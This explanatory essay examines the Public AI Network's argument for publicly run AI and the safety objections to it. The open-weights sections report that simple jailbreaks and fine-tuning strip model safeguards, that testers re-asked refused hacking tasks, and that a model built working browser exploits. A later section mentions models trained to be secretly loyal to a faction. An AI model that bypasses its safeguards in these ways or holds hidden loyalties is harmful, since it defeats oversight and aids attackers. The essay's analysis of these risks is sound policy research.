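# The Public AI Network's case against private frontier labs, and the safety objections to it

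## What the Public AI Network argues, and on what grounds

The Public AI Network is a coalition of researchers, technologists and policy specialists who want public institutions to build, run and govern artificial intelligence as infrastructure, much as they already run libraries, power grids and broadcasters. It formed in 2023 and works closely with Metagov, a nonprofit research group that studies governance in online communities. Joshua Tan, Metagov's co-founder and research director, and Brandon Jackson, a product manager there, have done much of the network's writing. Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, co-wrote one of its main papers with Tan in 2025. The network credits the phrase "public AI" to the technologists Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who published an essay on the idea in 2023, and it developed its own definition in a series of open discussions.

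The network criticises frontier labs, organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models of their time. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model to answer users is called inference, and it uses computing power every time. Most frontier labs keep their best weights on their own servers and sell access. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A smaller group publishes fully open models, which also include their training data and code. Even a fully open model does not by itself meet the network's definition of public AI, which requires a system to be publicly accessible, accountable to the public and permanently maintained as a public good.

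### The argument of the white paper

The fullest statement of the case is *Public AI*, a white paper that the Public AI Network (2024) released for an event at the Library of Congress. Tan, Jackson and six colleagues from organizations such as the Aspen Institute and Chatham House wrote it in a personal capacity.

The Public AI Network begins by arguing that few organisations can pay for the computing power, data, specialist staff and legal compliance a developer needs before it earns anything. Those that can then gain a further advantage, because users' feedback helps them improve the system, and a better system draws more users. The network cites the law scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman for this account. It concludes that large models are prone to natural monopoly, a condition in which one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could.

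The network's next argument is about lock-in. In 2024 the labs were selling access cheaply or giving it away, and the network thinks the public should distrust these offers because people form habits around cheap products and companies build on them. Social media, search engines and app stores went through the same stage, and their owners raised prices or let quality slip once customers could no longer leave easily. The labs are also spending tens of billions of dollars, much of it from investors who will eventually want a return. When they do, the network predicts, managers under pressure will drop work that serves the public without earning money, and fact-checking and AI safety "may be the first to go". As evidence it points to technology companies that had already laid off their AI ethics staff by 2023.

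The network supports regulation but doubts that it is enough. It argues that rules lag behind a technology that changes this fast, and that regulators know less than the companies they supervise. Companies can also withhold products from a regulated market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model out of the European Union. The network's more fundamental objection is that a law can forbid a harmful product but can't make a company build a good model for a language with few speakers who would pay for it. Singapore had to fund that work itself, through a family of Southeast Asian language models named SEA-LION. The network adds that public projects would also help regulators, since engineers who have built such systems could later move into oversight.

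From this the network derives three requirements. Public access means that everyone can use the essential capabilities free or at cost. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control, through a regulator, a public institution or something newer such as a citizens' assembly, and that builders change course when the public objects. The requirement of permanent public goods means that no company may later enclose the system, whoever paid for it at the start. The network insists on all three because it thinks companies have already made looser terms such as "democratic AI" and "open source AI" meaningless, and it expects them to try the same with "public AI".

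A project could meet these requirements in several forms. The most modest is a set of public building blocks, such as computing clusters, datasets and base models, that startups and universities can use. The most ambitious is a full public utility that serves consumers directly. This would be a public option, a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them, and the competition would set a minimum standard of quality and limit prices. In 2024 the network could name no existing example. The network also wants new public goods that the market neglects, such as a medical adviser for people who cannot easily see a doctor.

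The network's evidence is economic reasoning and analogy. The BBC shows that a public body can run a trusted service alongside private competitors for decades, and the postal service shows that a flat, affordable price can lead to uses nobody planned. These examples show that public services can work this way, but provide little evidence of how often they do. The network also does not estimate the cost of a full public utility for AI.

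### Why open weights are not enough

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that public institutions have a role even when capable models are free to download, because models need more support than ordinary software. A programmer can run a free code library on a laptop, but a large model's weights are unusable until someone supplies specialised chips, further training, connections to other tools, an interface and staff to keep the service running. Funders sometimes pay for training but rarely for inference, so most people still reach open models through a commercial host.

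The paper compares the result to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that no reader can find anything without hiring a guide. The books remain a public good, but readers must now pay for access to their contents.

The other weakness is dependence on corporate sponsors. Meta's licence for its Llama models contained restrictions and allowed revocation, and nothing obliged the company to release the next version. Yet people were relying on such models. In late May 2025, one mid-sized Llama model drew about 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, against 900,000 for the nonprofit Pythia models and 29,000 for a comparable version of the fully open OLMo. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but a gap this large supports the narrower point that the popular open models came from well-funded companies.

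Tan and colleagues also respond to critics who say the market already delivers cheap, excellent models. They reply that access to a model does not give the public a say in how it is run, since a company can withdraw or change a service that millions depend on, and outsiders cannot inspect it. They give much the same reply to people who think open models plus commercial hosting already work, and add that public money would support that arrangement without replacing it. They say regulation can curb harm but does not guarantee anyone a usable system.

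The first reply is the strongest, because it would hold even in a market with low prices and many sellers. The reply about hosting is weaker, because users of open weights can move to another host if theirs closes, and this ability to move is a good part of what makes the weights valuable. Moving does not guarantee them the next model, so the argument supports public funding for training more clearly than it supports a public host. The paper also admits that subsidised inference would benefit Meta and other corporate publishers of open models.

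### The design of Airbus for AI

A single country would struggle to pay for training at the frontier. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers do it together, meaning countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan that have AI researchers and computing centres but no leading frontier lab. The proposal appeared in August, and the economist Diane Coyle is one of its four authors. Tan's work on it was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI.

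Tan and colleagues model their proposal on Airbus. In the late 1960s Europe's aerospace firms were each too small to compete with Boeing, so several governments pooled money and divided the work, with wings from Britain and fuselages from Germany. Tan and colleagues consider national AI spending wasteful for a similar reason. A country that spends $30 million on a national model, or $500 million on a data centre, gets useful research but no rival to the leading labs, and its neighbours then spend similar sums on the same thing.

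Under the proposal, each country would nominate a national entity, which might be a company such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory, or a partnership between the two. A joint Public AI Company would handle the work that benefits from scale: training the base models, sharing computing power and expertise, marketing, and offering a single product. The national entities would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines own and fly the aircraft that Airbus builds.

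The company would start with a team of ten, who would spend three months and about $150,000 of computing time building a first product on existing open models. It would train its own frontier models only later. To limit political interference, the proposal rules out permanent national quotas and calls for milestones, with an orderly shutdown if the company misses them.

An appendix sketches how a national entity could operate as a regulated utility. In electricity, a regulator values a network's wires and substations and allows it a fixed return on that sum, rather than a profit on each unit of power. An AI utility's equivalent assets would be computing clusters, research facilities and shared data. If the regulator valued them at $1 billion and allowed, say, 6 per cent, the utility could earn $60 million a year. In exchange, it would have to offer everyone affordable access. Because models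 age quickly, it would write off its investment over two or three years instead of decades. A small charge on revenue would pay for independent safety audits.

The Public AI Network acknowledges that the comparison with Airbus fails in two ways. Airliners sold to a few dozen buyers, many of them close to governments, so states could almost guarantee demand, whereas AI services have hundreds of millions of users who can switch in an afternoon. Aircraft designs also lasted for decades, while AI developers were releasing new models every quarter. The Airbus precedent therefore supports the claim that middle powers can pool production, but it gives much less reason to expect that anyone would choose the product.

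### Is the market a natural monopoly?

The prediction of lock-in and rising prices depends on the market closing. The formal test is whether one firm can produce a total quantity Q more cheaply than two firms can when they split it into Q₁ and Q₂:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs F and each answer costs c. One firm supplying all Q answers spends F + cQ, while two firms splitting the market spend 2F + cQ in total, since each has to train its own model. Where F is large compared with the whole market, this duplicated training cost can drive rivals out.

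Early economic research supported the network's case. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the market for the most advanced models had a strong tendency towards concentration, and suggested that governments might need to regulate the leading producers like public utilities. The Airbus proposal relies on a 2024 RAND study, which Tan and colleagues read as placing these models firmly among natural monopolies. But by October 2024, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, 14 companies had produced models that beat the original GPT-4, which had been the clear leader a year before.

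The most direct challenge is Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). It never mentions the network, but its main target is the work of Narechania and Sitaraman, whom the white paper cites on concentration. Goldstein and Salib argue that training is cheap relative to the market it opens. On their rough figures, a $1 billion training run and $5 billion of inference bring in more than $10 billion of revenue. In the formula, a second firm raises the industry's total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, which revenue still covers. The inequality holds, because one firm would be cheaper, but the saving is too small to keep a rival out.

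Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months, so a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $12.5 million in two years. Labs behind the leader can therefore offer a model close to the best one about six months later, at a fraction of the price. Goldstein and Salib also doubt the feedback loop in the white paper. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. This depends more on good problems than on a large stock of user conversations.

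Figures in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) are consistent with this account. The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. Eight developers now offer the best quality available at some price point, compared with two developers three years earlier, and they tend to hold that position for only a few months.

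But the OECD also expects the risks of concentration to grow, many of them in the infrastructure beneath the models. In 2023 three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud computing market, and Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for AI chips. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips, cloud services and ownership across several layers out of their analysis, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In 2026 the monopoly premise looks doubtful for models but much more plausible for computing power, which favours the network's most modest proposal, shared public computing, over a public rival to ChatGPT.

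The Airbus proposal is inconsistent about whether foundation models are natural monopolies. Its appendix says they are, but its main text describes language models as increasingly a commodity and says that open models are reducing the labs' margins. The second description weakens the case for a regulated monopoly. It may still suit a consortium that wants to enter the market while others abandon the expensive work of training base models, which is the opportunity the proposal describes.

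Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public option would bring large benefits, because private money is already plentiful, engineers and chips are scarce, and a state lab might mostly displace investment that would have happened anyway. But they would support a government project with a specific goal that the market is unlikely to pursue. Such a project would be close to the network's "new public goods", so the two sides disagree mainly about general-purpose public models.

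### Would private labs neglect safety?

The network's claim about safety is a forecast based on thin evidence. Layoffs of ethics staff show that companies will cut such teams when money is short. But those teams often worked on bias and fairness, so the layoffs reveal little about whether companies would cut work on dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The white paper also doesn't compare private labs with a public developer under similar pressure. A fair test would track labs' safety spending as their finances tighten, and examine whether outside evaluators see enough to verify what the labs report.

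The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the monopoly premise. A monopolist with comfortable profits can afford a large safety staff, even if it chooses not to hire one, while firms in fierce competition have less to spend. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which the leading AI companies earn margins of about 1 per cent, like grocery shops. If they are right, the pressure to economise on safety could be worse than the network feared. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, and they want governments to regulate AI because of its dangers, which they treat as a separate question from market power. The network's case would be stronger if it also separated the two, because competition can leave companies short of money for safety even without a monopoly.

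A public lab would still face some of the same commercial pressure as private labs, because the Public AI Company is supposed to win customers from ChatGPT and Claude, and its leaders would be free to make commercial decisions. The utility version, which is optional in the proposal, offers better protection because a regulator would guarantee its income and auditors would check its models.

### Four objections

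Even if the network is right about private labs, its remedy could also do harm. Critics have raised several objections, mostly to open weights or state-run AI in general rather than to this network. One is that open weights help people who want to misuse AI, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Another is that a well-funded public lab might add a competitor to the capability race, in which developers hurry to build stronger models and leave less time for safety. Some critics also doubt that governments can manage such projects competently.

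The last objection is that a government faction or a group of companies could capture a public project and use it for its own ends. Tan and colleagues accept that capture and inefficiency are real dangers, but point to GPS, the internet and the physics laboratory CERN as public successes. They judge it riskier to leave concentrated private power without an alternative, but do not say how they weighed the risks.

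## What measurements of open models show about misuse

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block dangerous requests, ban customers and, as a last resort, switch the model off. A developer who publishes the weights gives up nearly all of that control. The UK government's AI Security Institute sets out this objection in full in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor them, and the developer cannot undo the release. The paper discusses open weights in general and does not mention the Public AI Network.

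### How easily safeguards come off

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model answers anyway, and it can work on hosted models too. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data, changes the model's weights, so anyone who has downloaded them can do it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the cost and effort as minimal. It also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

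The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, ran simulated attacks at Anthropic and got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result, but other groups found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or biology tasks with possible military uses, set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive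 biology questions than American models did. When another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

These tests measured intact safeguards, but the evidence on altered models is cruder. Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models whose guardrails people have deliberately removed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Hundreds derive from gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing. The counts show that people routinely remove safeguards, but they don't measure how often attempts succeed or how capable the altered models remain.

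### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The danger of a stripped model depends on what it can do, and several groups have measured how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one capability index. Its hacking figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with published questions from those with private questions.

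| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, Amazon Ergo (American), on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
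| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the spread comes from the date on which the lag is measured. Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that reached an open model's score and counts the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Open models also look several months further behind on private benchmarks, probably because developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, to questions that are already on the internet.

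The lag also varies by skill. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than in overall ability, where it matched one from December 2025.

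Mozilla calculates that the length of task closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months. A lead of 4.4 months therefore lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

All these comparisons leave out models that labs have built but not released, so the real gap between open and closed models is probably larger. The hacking figures matter most for misuse. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable tool without safeguards. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

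### A worked example of marginal risk

Since capable open models already exist, the harm to attribute to a new one is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides a realistic baseline for misuse. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

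Suppose a criminal has $10,000, enough for ten such attacks. If a new public model needs $5,000 per attack, the criminal will keep using GLM-5.3 and the release adds no attacks. If the new model needs only $250, the same money buys 40 attacks, so the marginal effect of the release is 30 attacks. Someone misusing AI can choose the best tool available, so a new model adds danger only where it beats the existing ones on skill, price or ease of use.

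OpenAI applied similar reasoning to gpt-oss. Its staff fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use, and released it. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They also object that the standard shifts with each release. If every developer allows itself to release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases can add up to a large one that no single developer had to justify.

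### Where Apertus 1.5 stands

Apertus 1.5, which Swiss public institutions released in July 2026, is far from setting a new baseline for misuse. Scores that compare it directly with the leading models are hard to find. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, but Artificial Analysis' page on Apertus 70B gives no score even for that older version.

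Indirect evidence fairly consistently suggests that Apertus, a fully open model, is less capable than its competitors. In their technical report, *Apertus 1.5*, developers Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, although their smaller, 8-billion-weight model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the 70-billion-weight model trails far behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning on the Apertus team's own benchmarks. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models when it launched in 2025. His colleague says version 1.5 still falls short of other open models on tasks that require a series of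 independent actions, the kind of work a cyberattack involves.

The digital agency Liip put 20 questions, mostly about Zurich and its public services, to Apertus 1.5 and to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its OpenAI family. Apertus won 2, lost 6 and tied 12. The two systems used different search software, so the comparison is rough, and questions like these provide little evidence about misuse such as hacking.

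A misuser who can download Kimi or GLM therefore gains very little from Apertus, except perhaps in languages that stronger models handle badly. The developers trained Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages, so it might help someone write scams or propaganda in those languages. A risk assessment for a multilingual public model should cover this kind of misuse first.

This defence works only while the public model stays behind the frontier. Airbus for AI, the network's proposed consortium of middle powers, intends to train frontier models eventually. Suppose the best open model is five months behind the frontier on hacking, and the consortium publishes weights that are one month behind. Attackers would get the capability four months earlier, leaving defenders one month to prepare instead of five. If the consortium published weights at the frontier, defenders would have no time to prepare.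 If the consortium succeeds, the network will therefore lose its best answer to the misuse objection, unless the consortium keeps its strongest weights private.

### Tiered release, or no ban yet

Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before they publish weights, because nobody can undo a bad release. Under their tiered system, more capable models would face stricter conditions, and developers might give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. They argue that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could have serious consequences. They do not discuss the Public AI Network, and they are hardly opponents of public AI, since two of the three work on plans for a "CERN for AI".

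In mid-2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, says the companies argue that criminals will get open models regardless and that everyone else can use them for defence. Anthropic did not sign, and its own statement, as Alexander quotes it, supported only open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander adds that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in September found that they already do. According to Mozilla, the American government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

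Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he advises people worried about AI safety not to use their influence to push for a pre-emptive ban. He thinks governments resist paying to prevent a disaster, then react forcefully after the first small one. Because AI will make a terrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, he expects a small disaster to prompt a ban before a large one can happen. He would save political effort for threats that give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small attack might never come.

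He also says that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that he knows of none that makes opposing them central to its work. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open weights as a side effect. This is one well-informed observer's impression, and he admits it may be out of date.

Alexander's argument does not fully address irreversibility. A ban after the first disaster would stop the next release, but the model that caused the disaster would remain on private machines around the world. His relative calm about open models turning against humans depends on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give people time to prepare. A public consortium that published frontier weights would eliminate that lead.

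### Can the network answer the objection?

Members of the network recognised the risk early. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) write that public AI needs a way to limit uses such as producing persuasive misinformation, creating dangerous substances and finding software vulnerabilities, while remaining accessible to the public. A public body could monitor how people use a system or govern how developers create it. The paper emphasises the second and notes that models on private devices are hard to monitor. It also accepts that transparency may be "in direct tension with safety" for some models, and suggests public audits and degrees of transparency.

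A public body that governs a model's creation can choose the training data, test for dangerous skills and decide against a release. The Apertus team published a charter of principles for its model's behaviour, and before release it tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons, hacking and disinformation. But fine-tuning can undo principles trained into a model. Erasing dangerous knowledge from the weights might last longer, although Özcan and colleagues report criticism that such methods weaken useful abilities or fail against determined users. Hacking is particularly hard to guard against, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker. For a frontier model, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights.

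Conditions on downloads cannot replace that decision. On Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* page, users must accept a use policy and share their email address before downloading the model, and the developers advise them to fetch new weights every six months. These measures help the team send updates to cooperative users, but they do not stop anyone from keeping an old copy or passing it on, which the licence allows.

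A hosted public service would avoid the problem, and the network's definition permits one. People can use a model through a website while the weights stay on a public server, and Vincent and colleagues considered a public body that publishes summary statistics "but not all model weights". Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announces a website of this kind for Apertus 1.5, although the weights are also public. Visitors can talk to the smaller model without logging in. That is reasonable for a weak model, but the operator of a dangerous one would need accounts so that it could ban people, and staff or software to look for abuse in users' prompts. Users would lose some privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. Researchers who need the weights could apply for them under the verified access that Özcan and colleagues propose.

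The network's promise of permanence also poses a safety problem. AISI counts it as a benefit of open weights that no provider can change or withdraw a model that users depend on, but this makes a dangerous release irreversible. The network mainly requires that no company later enclose a public system. A public body could meet that requirement and still withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers, as long as it kept a safer one running. The network could therefore promise to maintain the service but not any particular model. A public host would then have the same power over its users that Tan and colleagues criticise in companies, and its advantage would have to come from public control over how it used that power.

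A public lab at the frontier could also offer a model through a hosted service first and publish the weights only after other developers' open models had matched its dangerous skills. By then the release would add little risk. The wait would be roughly four to seven months, based on how far AISI and Epoch AI found open models trailing the frontier in hacking in 2026. During that time, users would depend on the public host much as they now depend on a private lab.

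## Whether a public lab would speed up the race or concentrate power in the state

A public lab would avoid most of the misuse problem if it kept its best weights on its own servers. It would still be a new developer near the frontier, backed by governments, and critics worry that it could push rivals to develop AI faster or give a government too much power. Nobody has yet run a public lab at the frontier, so both worries are based on hypothetical scenarios.

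### How one more lab changes the race

To stay ahead in a capability race, a leading lab can pause for safety work only until its nearest rival catches up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If a public lab comes within one month, the leader can pause for one month instead of three. If the public lab is eight months behind, the leader can still pause for three, because the existing rival is closer. The objection therefore depends on a public lab coming closer to the leader than any private lab already does. That condition is hard to meet in 2026 because, according to OECD figures, several developers already compete closely at the front.

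A public lab might also add computing power. Tan and colleagues count more than $18 billion of public commitments to AI infrastructure in the G7 countries for 2024 and 2025, a small fraction of what the largest American technology firms invest in a single year. Governments are buying this hardware anyway, so the consortium would mainly move it from many small projects to a few large training runs. The utility version could add more, because its income would grow with the value of its computing clusters, and Tan and colleagues list over-investment among its risks.

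Publishing methods or weights would help other labs catch up. Tan and colleagues suggest that regulators might tie a utility's permitted investments to open-weight releases or independent audits. Tying them to open-weight releases would reward the utility for sharing its advances with every rival. American or Chinese leaders might also respond to a strong consortium by pushing their own labs harder. But governments that already see themselves in a race with a superpower may barely react to a smaller entrant.

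Public labs could slow the race by making victory less profitable. A lab's reason to rush is roughly

gain from rushing = V × Δp

where V is the value of being first and Δp is the extra chance of being first that a lab gets by cutting its safety testing. If V is $10 billion and a month less of testing adds 5 percentage points, rushing is worth $500 million. A public option that held prices down and halved V would halve the gain. This works only if the prize is mostly commercial, because cheap chatbots do nothing to reduce military advantage or national prestige. Lower profits could also leave private labs with less money for safety, as in the low-margin future that Goldstein and Salib describe.

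A lab without investors pressing for returns could choose to move more slowly, and its charter could require it to finish safety tests before each release, whatever its rivals did. In the Airbus proposal, however, Tan and colleagues want the consortium to "act with the speed and coherence of a single lab" and to win customers from private ones. Their shutdown rule would not stop a project that was growing well but had become dangerous.

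Supporters can argue that the consortium would pool projects that now compete, though this would slow the race only if it absorbed a serious competitor. The middle powers have no leading lab to merge, so the consortium would not reduce the number of frontier labs and might add one. A public lab would hardly affect the race if it trailed, but would probably speed it up if it reached the frontier, unless its founders adopted rules that required caution.

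### The case against a single Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one centralised Western AGI project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. The paper does not discuss the network.

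Merging the Western labs would end most racing between them. Hadshar and Davidson expect only a modest gain, because a government could instead regulate competing labs, and competitors have their own reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that founded the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop.

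Security could also improve or worsen. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps earlier. If it grew much larger than the labs it replaced, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the risk that it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, little commercial reason to sell its best systems widely, and close ties to one government. A small group could then seize control more easily, by keeping the strongest models to itself or training them to be secretly loyal to it. A founding law could limit the project's powers and require it to share access, but Hadshar and Davidson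 point out that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. They call their work a rough research note and warn against confidence on either side.

The network wants a public lab to be one of several labs, so this reasoning about power mostly supports its proposal. A public lab would add a team able to recognise misconduct at other labs, and would give people another supplier if private labs overcharged or refused them. Hadshar and Davidson's fears about China's response depend on the West combining its computing power, which a consortium of middle powers could not do.

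Their reassurance about regulation is most plausible when one government oversees all the competing labs, as Washington could with the American ones. It is less convincing for a consortium based in Canada, Germany and Japan, which would fall largely outside American law, so any shared limit on speed would need an agreement between countries. The consortium would also create another set of frontier weights for spies to steal.

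### Two plans for a leading international project

Some people who worry about racing want a public project strong enough to end it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI", modelled on the jointly funded physics laboratory. It would be a growing coalition of countries and companies that eventually became the leading developer. The coalition would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then do joint safety research and agree on a plan for scaling up. It would pool its resources to build AI far beyond human ability only after those steps, and would then distribute versions of that AI around the world.

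The plan depends on a lead so large that the project can slow down when safety requires it and a small rival that cuts corners still cannot catch up. Brundage admits that pooling would also speed up AI progress during the scaling stage. Each company has much less than half of the relevant computing power, and each has found methods that the others lack, so combining their resources should produce stronger systems. He calls this the most dangerous step but thinks even a fairly reckless version may be safer than the present course. The argument fails if members pool capabilities before finishing the security and safety work, and commercial or military pressure could easily tempt them to do so.

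The network's consortium would have less of this protection because it would aim to catch up with several strong labs. A lab that joins the race without leading it adds competition but gains no room to slow down. Unlike Brundage, Tan and colleagues also don't set out a stage of security and safety research before the consortium trains frontier models.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and proposes a temporary monopoly for a coalition of mostly democratic countries. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need a two-thirds majority. The other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so with all their votes the United States would have 67 per cent, just over the threshold.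 The data centres would have kill switches that every founding member could use.

Its author argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each government fears being overpowered by the others and will demand checks. The author prefers the plan only tentatively, because it would be unusual and could lead to bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. In a later note, the author is more doubtful, now thinking that AI is less likely to improve itself explosively and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make it safe. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. The paper also mentions an "Airbus for AGI", a rival project that other democracies could threaten to build, cutting corners, if Washington refused to share control. The network instead presents a similar project as a public service.

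Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a further reason to prefer several governments over a private lab. If AI improved so quickly that the first project to reach AGI could dominate the world, that project's governing board would in effect become a world government. Companies did not design their boards for political power, while democracies have long experience of limiting it. Forethought says this is one consideration, not an overall case. It also notes that a private lab is the least likely to reach that position, because the government above it has police and an army and could step in, whereas a government's own lab has no such force above it.

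The network has some support among people concerned with catastrophic risk. Besides the Future of Life Institute's grant to Tan, the Airbus paper acknowledges comments from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and now one of the best-known people warning about its dangers. It also cites his work and the institute's for the claim that spreading control among several countries is safer than centralising it. The grant and the comments show that the safety community is not uniformly hostile, though they are not an endorsement of every part. This may be because, as Brundage's plan suggests, someone who fears a private race may accept the risks of a public project in exchange for more control over its pace.

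### How a government could misuse a public lab

A government that pays for a model could press the developers to change its answers. The United States has already tried this with models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the *Preventing Woke AI* order, which requires language models that federal agencies use to follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must write these principles into contracts and may end a contract if the supplier violates them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time.

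Vought, the White House budget director, set out the order's details in a December memorandum to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and had to give staff a way to report models that broke the rules. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out that the guidance reads much like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts, even though the president's AI adviser had said the order was mainly aimed at diversity policies.

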